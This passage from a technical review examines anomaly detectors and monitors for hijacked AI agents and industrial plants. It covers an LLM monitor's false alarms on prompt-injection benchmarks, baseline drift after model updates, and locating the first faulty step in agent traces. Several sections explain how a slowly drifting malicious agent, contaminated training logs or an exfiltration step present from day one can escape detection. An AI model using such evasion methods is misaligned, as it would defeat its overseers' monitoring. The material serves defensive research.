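Only one detector, AlignmentCheck, worked on both of Abbasi and colleagues' benchmarks. It is a set of instructions that Meta published for using a language model as a monitor. The monitor receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but not the tools' responses, which contain the planted instructions. It judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. Its designers did not train it on either benchmark.

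The monitor had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the results with the monitor's standard rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong.

| Model | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
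| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

With the open model, more than nine alarms in ten would be false on either benchmark. The commercial model did much better on AgentDojo, where about one alarm in three would be true. That estimate is based on only about 15 false alarms, so its 95% interval is wide, from 0.203 to 0.591. Some of those false alarms may be refusals to answer, which the standard rule counts as alarms. The model refused 174 times on AgentDojo. Without the refusals, its false-positive rate was 0.028.

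On AgentDrift, the commercial model raised more false alarms than the open one, but the open model may have had an advantage because AgentDrift's sessions came from a model in the same Llama family. The AgentDojo results may also overstate how well both models perform, because Meta had evaluated the instructions on that benchmark. The monitor depends on familiar tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all of them from the open model, its AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

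### Unfamiliar events and normal-only training

Abbasi and colleagues' trained detectors all learned from labelled attacks, so applying these lessons about new tools to normal-only detectors is an inference. A normal-only detector would probably have at least as much trouble, because a new tool would pose the same problem for an agent's detector as the dosing pump P-201 did for the detector at SWaT.

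Software logs provide more direct evidence. DeepLog is an LSTM that learns to predict the next event in a log and raises an alarm when a different one occurs. *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021) points out that DeepLog treats every new type of event as an anomaly, because it can't predict an event it has never encountered. In *Leveraging Log Instructions in Log-based Anomaly Detection* (2022), about 27% of the events in one set of test logs were new. Some of them were normal, and flagging them lowered DeepLog's precision.

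Unknown events can also hide an attack or a fault. *Try with Simpler* (2023) compares two similar stretches of a log, one normal and one abnormal, both containing two new event types. DeepLog flagged the normal stretch because it couldn't predict the new events. A PCA detector missed the abnormal stretch because it counted only known event types. A new tool's effect on a detector therefore depends on how engineers encode it. If the software ignores unknown tools, the detector will miss anything an attacker does with them.

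A software update can introduce many new patterns or only a few. *LLM meets ML* (2024) compares logs from two data-processing programs, Hadoop and Spark, before and after a major version update. In Hadoop, 84% of the new version's log sequences had already appeared in the old version's logs, compared with only half in Spark.

Normal-only training lets an operator fit the detector to the company's own sessions, instead of relying on a detector trained on someone else's attacks to transfer. Dropout should also work, since hiding tool names in normal sessions requires no attack labels. But it would teach the model to treat unknown tools as normal. If an attacker then got the agent to use a tool it had never needed before, the detector would miss one of the clearest signs that something was wrong.

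## Keeping the model of normal current after updates

An operator who connects a new tool to an agent can let the agent use it for a while and then refit the detector on data from that period, just as a plant engineer can after replacing a valve. Refitting should stop the false alarms caused by the change, but it also treats everything in that period as normal, including any attack or fault that nobody noticed.

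### What changes normal behaviour

*DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) lists the main causes of drift in a plant: staff install, remove or reconfigure devices, workflows change, equipment wears out, and interference disturbs the communication links. For agents, *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points to changes in the underlying model, its safety training and the documents it searches, which often belong to another company. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds changes in who uses the system and what they ask it to do. The last column of the table is an inference.

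| System | Change | Does the operator know in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Replaced or added equipment, new firmware | Yes |
| Plant | New workflow or operating range | Usually |
| Plant | Wear, interference | No |
| Agent | New system prompt (its standing instructions), tools or permissions | Yes |
| Agent | Move to a new model version | Yes |
| Agent | Provider alters the model without renaming it | No |
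| Agent | Different mix of tasks or users | Sometimes |
| Agent | New content in documents, web pages or memory | Rarely |

The people who run the detector may not know about a change even when the operator does. In 2020, SWaT staff knowingly ran tank T401 at lower levels, but the detector still raised alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that someone can edit an agent's instructions outside the company's approval process, which changes the agent's job without updating its official record.

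Changes by the model's provider are harder to plan for. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a model's weights, safety policies and servers while customers keep using the same address. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example. Its researchers ran the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, eight times in each month. Their main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. They call a silent update the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, and a fault in the test could also produce eight zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the model's address had not changed.

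SWaT's recordings also show drift within a couple of weeks. Abdelaty and colleagues found that AIT-201, the chemical sensor whose error rose after pump P-201 started, read between 251 and 272 in the normal recording and between 168 and 267 in the attack recording. Many detectors use min-max scaling, which puts all the training data between 0 and 1. On that scale, a reading of 168 becomes about −4.

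### The effect on a fixed threshold

Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 normal sessions a day, the anomaly scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold is set so that 0.1% of sessions, or 10 a day, exceed it. The threshold is then 3.09 standard deviations above the average score. If an update raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 2.09 standard deviations above the new average, and 1.8% of normal sessions, or about 180 a day, exceed it.

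| Change in normal scores | Share above the threshold | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 0.48% | 48 |
| Up by one standard deviation | 1.8% | 183 |
| Up by two standard deviations | 13.8% | 1,378 |
| Same average, spread 50% wider | 2.0% | 197 |
| Down by one standard deviation | 0.002% | 0.2 |

The case in the last row may be the most dangerous, because the only visible sign is that the alarms almost stop, which looks like an improvement. If hijacked sessions scored four standard deviations above the normal average before the update, the detector caught 82% of them. If the update lowers their scores by one standard deviation too, it catches 46%.

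Real scores rarely follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide. Abdelaty and colleagues tested the effect on SWaT by adding random noise to the sensor readings. The precision of Kravchik and Shabtai's 2018 fixed-threshold detector fell from 0.87 to an average of about 0.31. The detector still caught nearly every attack, but it flagged so much normal operation that the researchers considered its output unusable.

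### A new tool in a group of agents

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) measured how updates affect a detector trained on normal agent runs. The detector uses LSTM autoencoders, as some plant detectors do. Its inputs include running time, the amount of text processed, the number of different tools used and embeddings of what the agents wrote. The paper tested two changes, one at a time, to an application in which three agents plan a trip.

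Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the false-positive rate only slightly, from 0.250 to 0.270, and lowered accuracy from 0.850 to 0.815. Adding a tool for checking the weather raised the false-positive rate to 0.890 and cut precision from 0.791 to 0.502. These figures imply that the detector then flagged about 90% of abnormal runs and 89% of normal ones, so its alarms barely helped distinguish the two.

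This result agrees with the tool-masking test by Abbasi and colleagues, but here the detector learned from normal runs and the tool was actually new. The result covers only one tool in one small application. Even before the change, the detector flagged a quarter of normal runs, so it was far from usable.

Training the detector takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, or a little over an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting the data is probably a bigger obstacle. Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and used abnormal runs to help choose the threshold. An operator who followed the same procedure after an update would need new normal and abnormal runs.

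### DAICS and the technician's feedback

Abdelaty and colleagues built DAICS to adapt to changes at a plant without full retraining. When a technician reports a false alarm to the system, it adjusts only the part that raised the alarm.

DAICS stores every combination of actuator (pump and valve) states in the normal log, and any other combination sets off an alarm. SWaT's log has only 146 combinations. For sensors, a neural network takes 60 seconds of readings from the whole plant, skips 50 seconds and forecasts the next four. One branch of the network memorises relationships in the training data, while another learns more general patterns. The network then splits into output sections, each forecasting the sensors connected to one controller.

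Each section has its own threshold. A second, smaller network forecasts the normal error from recent errors, and DAICS updates the threshold by adding a fixed margin to this forecast. DAICS raises a sensor alarm only if the error stays above the threshold for 30 seconds.

When the technician marks an alarm as false, DAICS does one of two things:

- If an unfamiliar combination of actuator states caused the alarm, it adds that combination to the stored list.
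- If a group of sensors caused it, it retrains that group's output section on 32 recent samples that include the false alarm. The 100 training passes take about 0.4 seconds in total.

The rest of the network doesn't change. The technician needs to know the plant well enough to tell a harmless change from an attack, but doesn't need to understand the network or choose a threshold.

| Dataset | Feedback | False alarms | F1 |
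|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Off | 1,251 | 77.7% |
| SWaT | On | 645 | 88.9% |
| WADI | Off | 684 | 56.2% |
| WADI | On | 226 | 80.4% |

Using feedback to adapt to the plant roughly halved DAICS's false alarms at SWaT and cut them by two-thirds at WADI, without obviously causing it to miss more attacks. With feedback, it detected 33 of SWaT's 36 attacks, one of them only after the attack had ended, and 14 of WADI's 15.

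Abdelaty and colleagues calculate that the 645 false alarms would still have required the technician to intervene 6.6 times an hour, which assumes that the attack recording lasted about four days. The recording covers 125 hours, which gives 5.2 interventions an hour. At either rate, DAICS alone would use up most or all of the six alarms an hour that one control-room target allows from all sources combined. Abdelaty and colleagues consider the rate manageable at SWaT but are less confident about more complex plants.

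They also tried reporting only alarms that lasted for a minimum time, which they call a grace time.

| Grace time at SWaT | Interventions an hour | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 33 |
| 5 seconds | 1.96 | 33 |
| 20 seconds | 0.95 | 28 |

Waiting five seconds removed 70% of the interventions, more than the feedback did, and caused no additional attacks to be missed. At WADI, however, the same delay lowered precision, recall and F1.

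The experiment favored DAICS in some ways. It used recordings, so the feedback presumably came from the dataset's labels rather than from an operator, who could get tired or mistake an attack for maintenance. Abdelaty and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best F1. They must have used the attack recordings to do this, because calculating F1 requires attacks and their validation data had none.

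Another problem is that the labels mark as normal the hours a tank takes to settle after an attack. If the feedback followed these labels, DAICS was learning to treat the after-effects of attacks as normal, which could make a repeat of the same attack harder to detect. Abdelaty and colleagues report no test of this.

### Retraining too seldom or too often

A detector that never updates raises more false alarms as the system changes, but constant updates can teach it to treat an attacker's behavior or a worsening fault as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates both problems in a simulation.

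A control chart is a factory method that raises an alarm when a measurement is more than a set number of standard deviations from its average over a reference period. The simulated system had five agents that answered questions from memory and asked one another for new information. Helm and colleagues regularly asked all the agents 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time, and condensed the agents' answers into one number for the chart.

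When the reference period was fixed early in the simulation, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Most of these alarms disappeared when the reference period always covered the latest 200 steps.

The researchers then made one agent turn malicious. From step 400, it replied more and more often with a fixed phrase instead of an answer, until it did so 75% of the time. The moving chart raised clear alarms when this change took ten steps. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the agent's behaviour and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and didn't recover.

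For example, suppose an attacker raises the anomaly score by 0.005 standard deviations per step. After 800 steps the score has risen by four standard deviations, which a detector with a fixed baseline would easily catch. But a baseline that averages the last 200 steps lags by only about 100 steps, so the current score is about half a standard deviation above it.

Helm and colleagues prove a more general version. If the damage depends on the total number of malicious replies, an attacker can spread the same number over a period long enough to make the change within any one reference window negligible. CUSUM, which adds up small errors, doesn't solve the problem if its baseline moves too. With a fixed baseline, it also adds up legitimate changes. The researchers suspect that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every attacker, but they haven't proved this.

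The proof depends on malicious replies having a lasting effect. A slow attacker would achieve less against agents that corrected old errors faster than new ones arrived. The simulation was also much simpler than real tool use, and most of the repeated runs replaced the language model with a formula to save money. The weakness of a moving baseline doesn't depend on these details, though, because any baseline fitted only to recent data will shift along with a slow change.

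DAICS limits this risk by updating its forecasts only when a technician approves. But its thresholds follow recent errors automatically, so a slow attack might raise them. Abdelaty and colleagues did not test this.

### Contaminated training data

A single retraining can also spoil a detector if the new log contains an attack that nobody noticed. In Ozbek and colleagues' contamination tests on SWaT, adding attack records equal to 1% of the normal training data, or less than an hour of data at one record a second, ruined some of the best detectors.

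| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 with contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares the density of neighbouring records) | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder without LSTM | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The LSTM autoencoder scored highest on clean data, but its F1 fell from 0.881 to 0.440 at the 1% level. The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%. The lowest scores in the table, 0.20 to 0.22, are about what a detector would get by flagging every record.

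With a nearest-neighbour detector, each attack record in the training data becomes a neighbour for similar attacks later, which makes those attacks look more normal. PCA and the SVM summarise the training data as a whole, so a few bad records have less influence. An operator who expects to retrain often on logs that nobody has checked closely therefore has a reason to accept PCA's slightly lower score on clean data.

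Contamination with randomly chosen attack records usually did more harm than contamination with those closest to the normal average, at least in small amounts. Adding random noise to normal records had little effect at the one noise level tested.

Real contamination could do more or less harm than these figures suggest. The thresholds came from clean, labelled data, which a plant with contaminated logs might not have. Ozbek and colleagues also drew the added records at random from the attack data, so the LSTM autoencoder's 30-second windows mixed seconds from unrelated attacks. An undetected fault would instead produce a continuous stretch of similar readings, and the experiment doesn't measure how much harm that would do.

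### Faults present from the first day

If an error was present when training began and never stopped, the detector learns it as part of normal operation. For example, if a flow meter has always read 5% too low, the model learns to forecast the low reading. Collecting more data won't help, because the new data will have the same error. The detector may raise an alarm when someone repairs the meter.

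The same should be true of agents. If an agent has copied every customer's message to an outside address since its first day, a detector trained on its sessions will learn that step as routine, and would be more likely to flag a session without the copy than one with it. Helm and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker already active during the reference period influences the standard for judging all later behaviour.

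Naagarajan and Streif's detector still worked when about 30% of its reference runs were failures, but most of those runs were sound. A fault that occurs in every run leaves no sound examples, so the operator needs information from outside the training log to find it, such as a second meter or a list of approved email recipients.

### Remedies for agents

The main proposals for keeping an agent's baseline current have much less experimental support than DAICS has in plants.

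| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Replay fixed tasks on the old and new versions | Proposed |
| Build a separate baseline for each version | Proposed; one simulation tested a related monitor |
| Test for a change in the distribution of scores | Used on SWaT sensor data; proposed for agents |
| Have a person approve each new baseline | Proposed; DAICS tested approval of individual alarms on plant recordings |

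#### Replaying fixed tasks

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes treating a new model like any other software dependency. The company runs a set of tests on it, and a failure blocks the update until someone reviews it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends something similar for language models that help control industrial plants. Engineers would lock the model version, log it with every decision and replay recorded faults after each update. They would judge the new version by whether a separate checking program accepts its actions, not by whether its wording matches the old version's.

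Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest using both a permanent set of tasks and a fresh one, and measuring how often the outcome changes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 12 of 200 requests end differently, *D* is 6%. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. Agents also vary from run to run, so an operator should first run the old version twice. If it disagrees with itself on 5% of requests, a *D* of 6% means very little.

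Replay can also help an anomaly detector separate changes in the model from changes in what users want, though this is an inference. The tasks stay the same, so higher scores on the new version's traces come from the model. Replaying the tasks every week could also reveal unannounced updates.

#### A baseline for each version

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending an agent when its model version changes, discarding the old baseline, and building and checking a new one before the agent returns to work. Their software would regularly query the provider for the current version. This check would miss the kind of update that *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* describes, which leaves the version name unchanged.

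For their highest-risk agents, they require at least 500 different records of the agent's reasoning. A service with 10,000 sessions a day could collect 500 in just over an hour, while one with 20 a day would need 25 days. But 500 sessions are too few to set a threshold that only 0.1% of normal sessions exceed, because on average fewer than one of the 500 would be above it. A new baseline would therefore need a provisional threshold, which would cause either more false alarms or more missed attacks.

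#### Testing for a change in scores

Raman and colleagues recommend retraining automatically when new data differ clearly from old data. They compared the 2015 and 2020 readings of the level sensor in SWaT's tank T401 with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

where *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of old and new values at or below *x*. (This *D* is unrelated to the one in *RADE*.) The test gave a p-value of practically zero, so a gap this large would be extremely unlikely if both sets of readings came from the same distribution.

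With enough data, the test also detects changes too small to matter. For two samples of 10,000 sessions, a gap of about 0.019 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations produces a gap of that size, and it would raise the false alarms in the earlier example from 10 a day to about 12. If statistical significance alone triggered retraining, the model would be retrained constantly, each time with a risk of including an attack in the training data. It would be better to retrain only when *D* exceeds a minimum size or false alarms exceed a set limit.

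Narayanan and Nagaraj had a different calibration problem in a simulation with 17 agents. Their monitor compares an agent's recent reasoning with its approved baseline. They set its limits by comparing two halves of the baseline, but those samples differed in size from the ones the monitor compared in use. As a result, it flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. Calibrating it with samples of the same size as those in use eliminated the false flags.

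None of these tests can identify the cause of a change, because many hijacked sessions shift the scores just as a new model does. Xie therefore proposes responding to an alarm by investigating, switching to a fallback or suspending a feature, and rebuilding the baseline only under the new conditions.

#### Approving a new baseline

Wang describes a partly automatic form of approval in Nautilus Compass, the tool that compares prompts with examples of good and bad habits. Users mark its alerts as true or false. The software then proposes new examples and weights, and accepts them only if they raise the AUROC on a test set by more than 0.005. The test set has 50 good and 50 bad prompts, which make 2,500 good-bad pairs. An update can therefore pass by ranking only about 13 more pairs correctly, and this could easily happen by luck. The method also requires labelled bad examples.

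Someone with only unlabelled sessions could read a random sample before approving the full set as training data. If 1% of the sessions were hijacked, a sample of 100 would include none of them 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 would include none 5% of the time. Reading 300 traces for each major update is feasible, provided the reader can recognise a hijack. If only one session in 10,000 were hijacked, the reader would need about 30,000 traces for the same 95% chance of including at least one. Ozbek and colleagues did not test contamination below 1%, so their results don't show whether such a low rate does any harm.

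## Finding the component or step behind an alarm

The simplest way to find the cause of an alarm is to pick the tag with the largest residual, which the detector has already calculated. At SWaT, this identified fewer than half of the components attackers had tampered with. Residuals may be even less reliable in agent traces, because an unusual action can be caused by something several steps earlier, such as a planted instruction.

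### Blaming the largest residual

An attack on one component disturbs others, and the model may predict those less accurately than the one attacked. Suppose an attacker fakes a high tank level, as in the attack on LIT-301, and the controller pumps the tank nearly empty. The flow beyond the pump then drops. The model doesn't forecast the drop, because the level still looks high, so a working flow meter has a large residual.

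The residual on the faked sensor may shrink in the meantime, because a predictor that relies on recent readings soon has the false level in its input and forecasts that it will continue. The figures below are invented.

| Time since the attack began | Residual on level sensor | Residual on flow meter | Tag blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.40 | 0.02 | Level sensor |
| 1 minute | 0.03 | 0.05 | Flow meter |
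| 5 minutes | 0.03 | 0.30 | Flow meter |

Kim and colleagues, whose detector caught 29 of 36 SWaT attacks, took the tag with the largest residual as their first guess at the attacked component and the tag with the second largest as their second. The 36 attacks had 53 targets, counting a component once for each attack that hit it. The method identified 25 of them, 22 on the first guess. Eleven of the 53 belonged to attacks the detector missed, so the method identified 25 of the 42 targets in the attacks it caught. Shalyga and colleagues' detector identified only 11.

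In attack 31, the attackers faked the reading of LIT-401, the level sensor in stage 4, but the method identified LIT-101, the level sensor in stage 1. The stage 1 model could attribute an anomaly only to tags in its own stage. An operator who trusted the result would have inspected a tank three stages away from the tampering.

The method was much better at finding sensors than actuators. Among detected attacks, the method identified about four-fifths of the targeted sensors but fewer than a third of the targeted pumps, valves and lamps. In attack 2, for instance, attackers switched on the backup pump P-102, but the valve MV-101 had the largest residual and the pump had the second largest.

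### A test with 156 manipulations

Fung and colleagues tested localisation on a much larger scale, using 43 manipulations from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from a simulator of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Each manipulation changes one tag, so an attack on three tags counts as three manipulations. In the simulator, they altered one sensor or actuator at a time by two to five standard deviations and recorded how the rest of the plant responded.

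The study compared five detectors. Three are neural networks that forecast all the tags together from the previous 50 records. The fourth, an autoregressive model, forecasts each tag from its own last ten values. The fifth, PASAD, reduces each tag's history to a few typical patterns and measures how far new readings depart from them. The table shows how often the attacked tag was among those with the largest errors when the alarm sounded.

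| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In top five | In top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Autoregressive model | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

The average rank is the attacked tag's position in the list divided by the number of tags. A rank of 0.1 means the tag is in the top tenth of the list, and a random ordering would give an average of about 0.5.

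PASAD and the autoregressive model detected the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues think this is because both treat each tag separately, so they also flag tags that are only reacting to the attack. One of Raman and colleagues' single-sensor predictors could therefore raise an alarm for a sensor that was only reacting to an attack.

Earlier tests had suggested that the largest residual works much better. Kravchik and Shabtai found the right location for eight of ten SWaT attacks, but they considered as many as four tags for some of the ten. They didn't report results for the other 22 attacks. Another study that Fung and colleagues cite used only two attacks.

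#### Eight other methods

Fung and colleagues also tried eight attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Researchers developed many of them for other uses of machine learning, such as image recognition. They work in three main ways:

- A counterfactual method replaces one tag's readings with their normal average and measures how much the total error falls.
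- A saliency map multiplies each input by the rate at which the total error changes with it, *x* × ∂*E*/∂*x*. Three variants average similar calculations over several versions of the input.
- LIME, SHAP and LEMNA run the detector on many slightly altered inputs and use the results to estimate each tag's influence. Fung and colleagues used them to explain only the largest residual.

In an artificial test where one altered tag was the only source of error, saliency maps and LEMNA beat the largest residual for every neural detector and dataset. But when the researchers used the 156 manipulations and ran each method at the moment of the alarm, the largest residual had a better average rank than saliency maps, SHAP or LEMNA, the three best methods from the artificial test.

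### Why the moment of detection matters

The attribution methods analyse the 50 seconds of readings before the alarm. If the alarm sounds ten seconds into an attack, 40 of those seconds are normal. If it sounds several minutes in, the readings may be full of the plant's reactions to the attack. The table gives the average rank of the attacked tag for the GRU, where lower is better.

| Alarm after the attack began | Manipulations | Largest residual | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
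|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 seconds | 38 | 0.205 | 0.248 | 0.207 | 0.402 |
| 50–99 seconds | 12 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| 100 seconds or more | 36 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.124 |

All three attribution methods did best in the middle period, but only 12 of the 86 alarms came then. When Fung and colleagues followed the same attacks over time with the convolutional network, the largest residual was accurate at first and then got worse, which fits the idea that a spreading disturbance hides its cause. The largest residual did best on the latest alarms, which seems to contradict this idea, but each row covers different attacks.

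They also tried starting the 50 seconds exactly when the attack began. LEMNA's average rank for the GRU improved from 0.242 to 0.083, while the average rank for the largest residual hardly changed. An operator wouldn't know the starting time during an attack, but an investigator could use the historian's records to try several possible starting times afterwards. LEMNA also worked on manipulations that the GRU had failed to detect, with an average rank of 0.136, compared with 0.352 for the largest residual. It could help explain damage that someone noticed without an alarm.

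### On-off actuators and gradual changes

Pumps and valves that are either on or off were hard to identify with any method. These are the GRU's average ranks when the 50 seconds start with the attack:

| Attacked tag | Largest residual | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.154 | 0.084 |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 0.385 | 0.034 |
| On-off actuator | 0.361 | 0.278 |

Attribution methods typically measure what happens when an input changes slightly. This makes sense for a valve that can be 40% or 41% open, but SWaT records a pump as 1 or 2, and a value of 1.1 has no meaning. Fung and colleagues suggest that the poor results likely come from treating such values as points on a continuous scale. They recommend modelling these values as separate states and accounting for which sensors depend on which actuators.

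Small manipulations and attacks on several tags at once were also harder to locate. LEMNA's average rank with the GRU was 0.067 for attacks on one tag and 0.252 for attacks on several. The attacks on several tags all came from SWaT and WADI, so part of that gap may reflect the difference between a physical plant and a simulator.

An attacker can make localisation harder by changing a reading gradually. In five simulated cases, Fung and colleagues compared a sudden jump in a sensor's reading with a steady rise to the same value. The GRU took an average of 1,316 seconds to detect the steady rise, compared with 242 for the jump. LEMNA's average rank worsened from 0.087 to 0.468, close to what guessing would give. The average rank for the largest residual worsened much less, from 0.064 to 0.072, although five cases are too few to establish how general this is.

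### Combining methods

Since different methods suit different attacks, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. They scaled the scores from the residual, the saliency map and LEMNA to make them comparable, and added them up:

sensor score = residual + saliency + LEMNA

actuator score = residual + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

The weight β reduces the residual's relative influence for actuators, because the residual is a poor guide to whether an actuator caused the alarm. Values from 1.5 to 3.25 worked best, and the researchers recommend using 2.5 and doing the calculation 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. They chose these settings using the same attacks they used to measure performance. But a plain average of the three methods also beat each method alone, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

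A small survey gives an idea of how useful the gain is. Seven people who worked with industrial control systems rated lists of suspect tags from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The researchers assigned each list an error rate, the chance that the attacked tag was missing from it. The higher rates below are roughly those of the largest residual at SWaT with the LSTM, and the lower ones are roughly those of the combined method.

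| Tags listed, out of 34 | Missing, largest residual | Rating | Missing, combined method | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 1.29 | 40% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.57 | 30% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.57 | 20% | 2.86 |
| 20 | 30% | 2.14 | 10% | 3.14 |

The participants gave a list of all 34 tags a score of 2.43, so they preferred it to any list as unreliable as the one produced by the largest residual. The combined method reached "moderately useful" only when it listed 20 tags, more than half of the plant's total. Three of the seven participants complained that false alarms already led them to search for faults that weren't there, and a wrong location would presumably make those searches longer.

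### Finding the first wrong step in an agent trace

For an agent, localisation means identifying the step where a run first went wrong. *TrajAD* describes a detector that learns to do this from labelled faults. The researchers started with 34,436 correct runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. They altered one step in a copy of a run, then had a language model write the remaining steps as if the error had occurred. Because they knew which step they had altered, they could label it automatically.

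They created three kinds of fault:

- The agent fails, for example because it reasons badly or calls the wrong tool.
- The agent completes the task but wastes steps, perhaps by going round in a loop.
- The agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

This produced 31,742 faulty runs. Reviewers checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the labelled step in 94.5% of them. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on the faulty runs and their correct originals. The trained model classifies a run as normal or faulty from its trace and, if it is faulty, locates the first error. An agent could then go back to the step before the error instead of starting again.

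| | Recall | F1 | Correct location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Same model without this training | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |

A location counts as correct only if the detector gives the right step number and its description of the error roughly matches the faulty content. The researchers added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying what was wrong.

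Localisation also transferred less well than detection. The researchers trained another version of the detector without the simulated physical tasks, then tested it on them. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a detector trained on all the tasks, but its localisation score was 38.3%, compared with 52.5% for the detector trained on all the tasks.

The method needs labelled faults, so it isn't trained only on normal operation. An operator could create faults from ordinary traces, as Advani did with GPT-5, but none of these three kinds of fault involves an attacker's instructions.

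### Results on the Who&When failure logs

Who&When tests the same skill on real failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs in which teams of agents failed at a task. (This is a different group from the one that built Skynet.) Three experts spent about 84 hours in total finding the "decisive error" in each log, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success:

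*t*\* = min{*t* : correcting step *t* makes the run succeed}

The labels are not always clear-cut. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial annotations and settled these cases by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the error in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. The best method found the right step in 14.2% of cases, and all three had close to zero accuracy on the longest logs. Trajectory Guard later flagged 92% of the same logs as abnormal, but it did not have to locate the error.

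Accuracy has since improved a great deal. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, traced how errors spread from step to step, then asked a language model which correction would have made the run succeed. The table compares results from methods that were not given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | 126 logs from automatically designed teams | 58 logs from a hand-built team |
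|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best of the three 2025 methods | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Both studies used GPT-4o, so most of the gain probably came from the method and not from a stronger model.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best result on all 184 logs together, finding the decisive error in 52.7% of them. Its method maps which steps use information from which earlier ones, and a language model then chooses the decisive error. The same model found the error in only 17.9% of logs when it received the whole log without this map. If an answer within three steps of the error counts as correct, the difference shrinks to 71.7% against 68.5%. That is a loose standard, because the 126 logs from automatically designed teams average only 8.7 steps (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026, *CoLFA*).

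Artificial faults are easier to locate than real ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro, a newer collection, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Deng and colleagues found the step containing the error in 80.3% of a sample of these failures. This difference in difficulty is a reason to expect TrajAD's detector, which also learned from inserted faults, to do worse on real ones.

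Training on labelled failures doesn't guarantee that a method will transfer either. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that a detector trained this way reached 88.5% step accuracy on Who&When Pro but 27.1% on another benchmark. An open language model without such training scored 23.9% there.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these methods to a residual detector. Its network turns each step into an embedding and gives it an anomaly score, and it is trained partly by predicting embeddings. But it learns mainly from labelled failures. In the tests in *RecordRoute*, *StepFinder*'s step accuracy fell from 73.3% on Who&When Pro to 11.0% on the second benchmark.

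### When the cause comes before the unusual action

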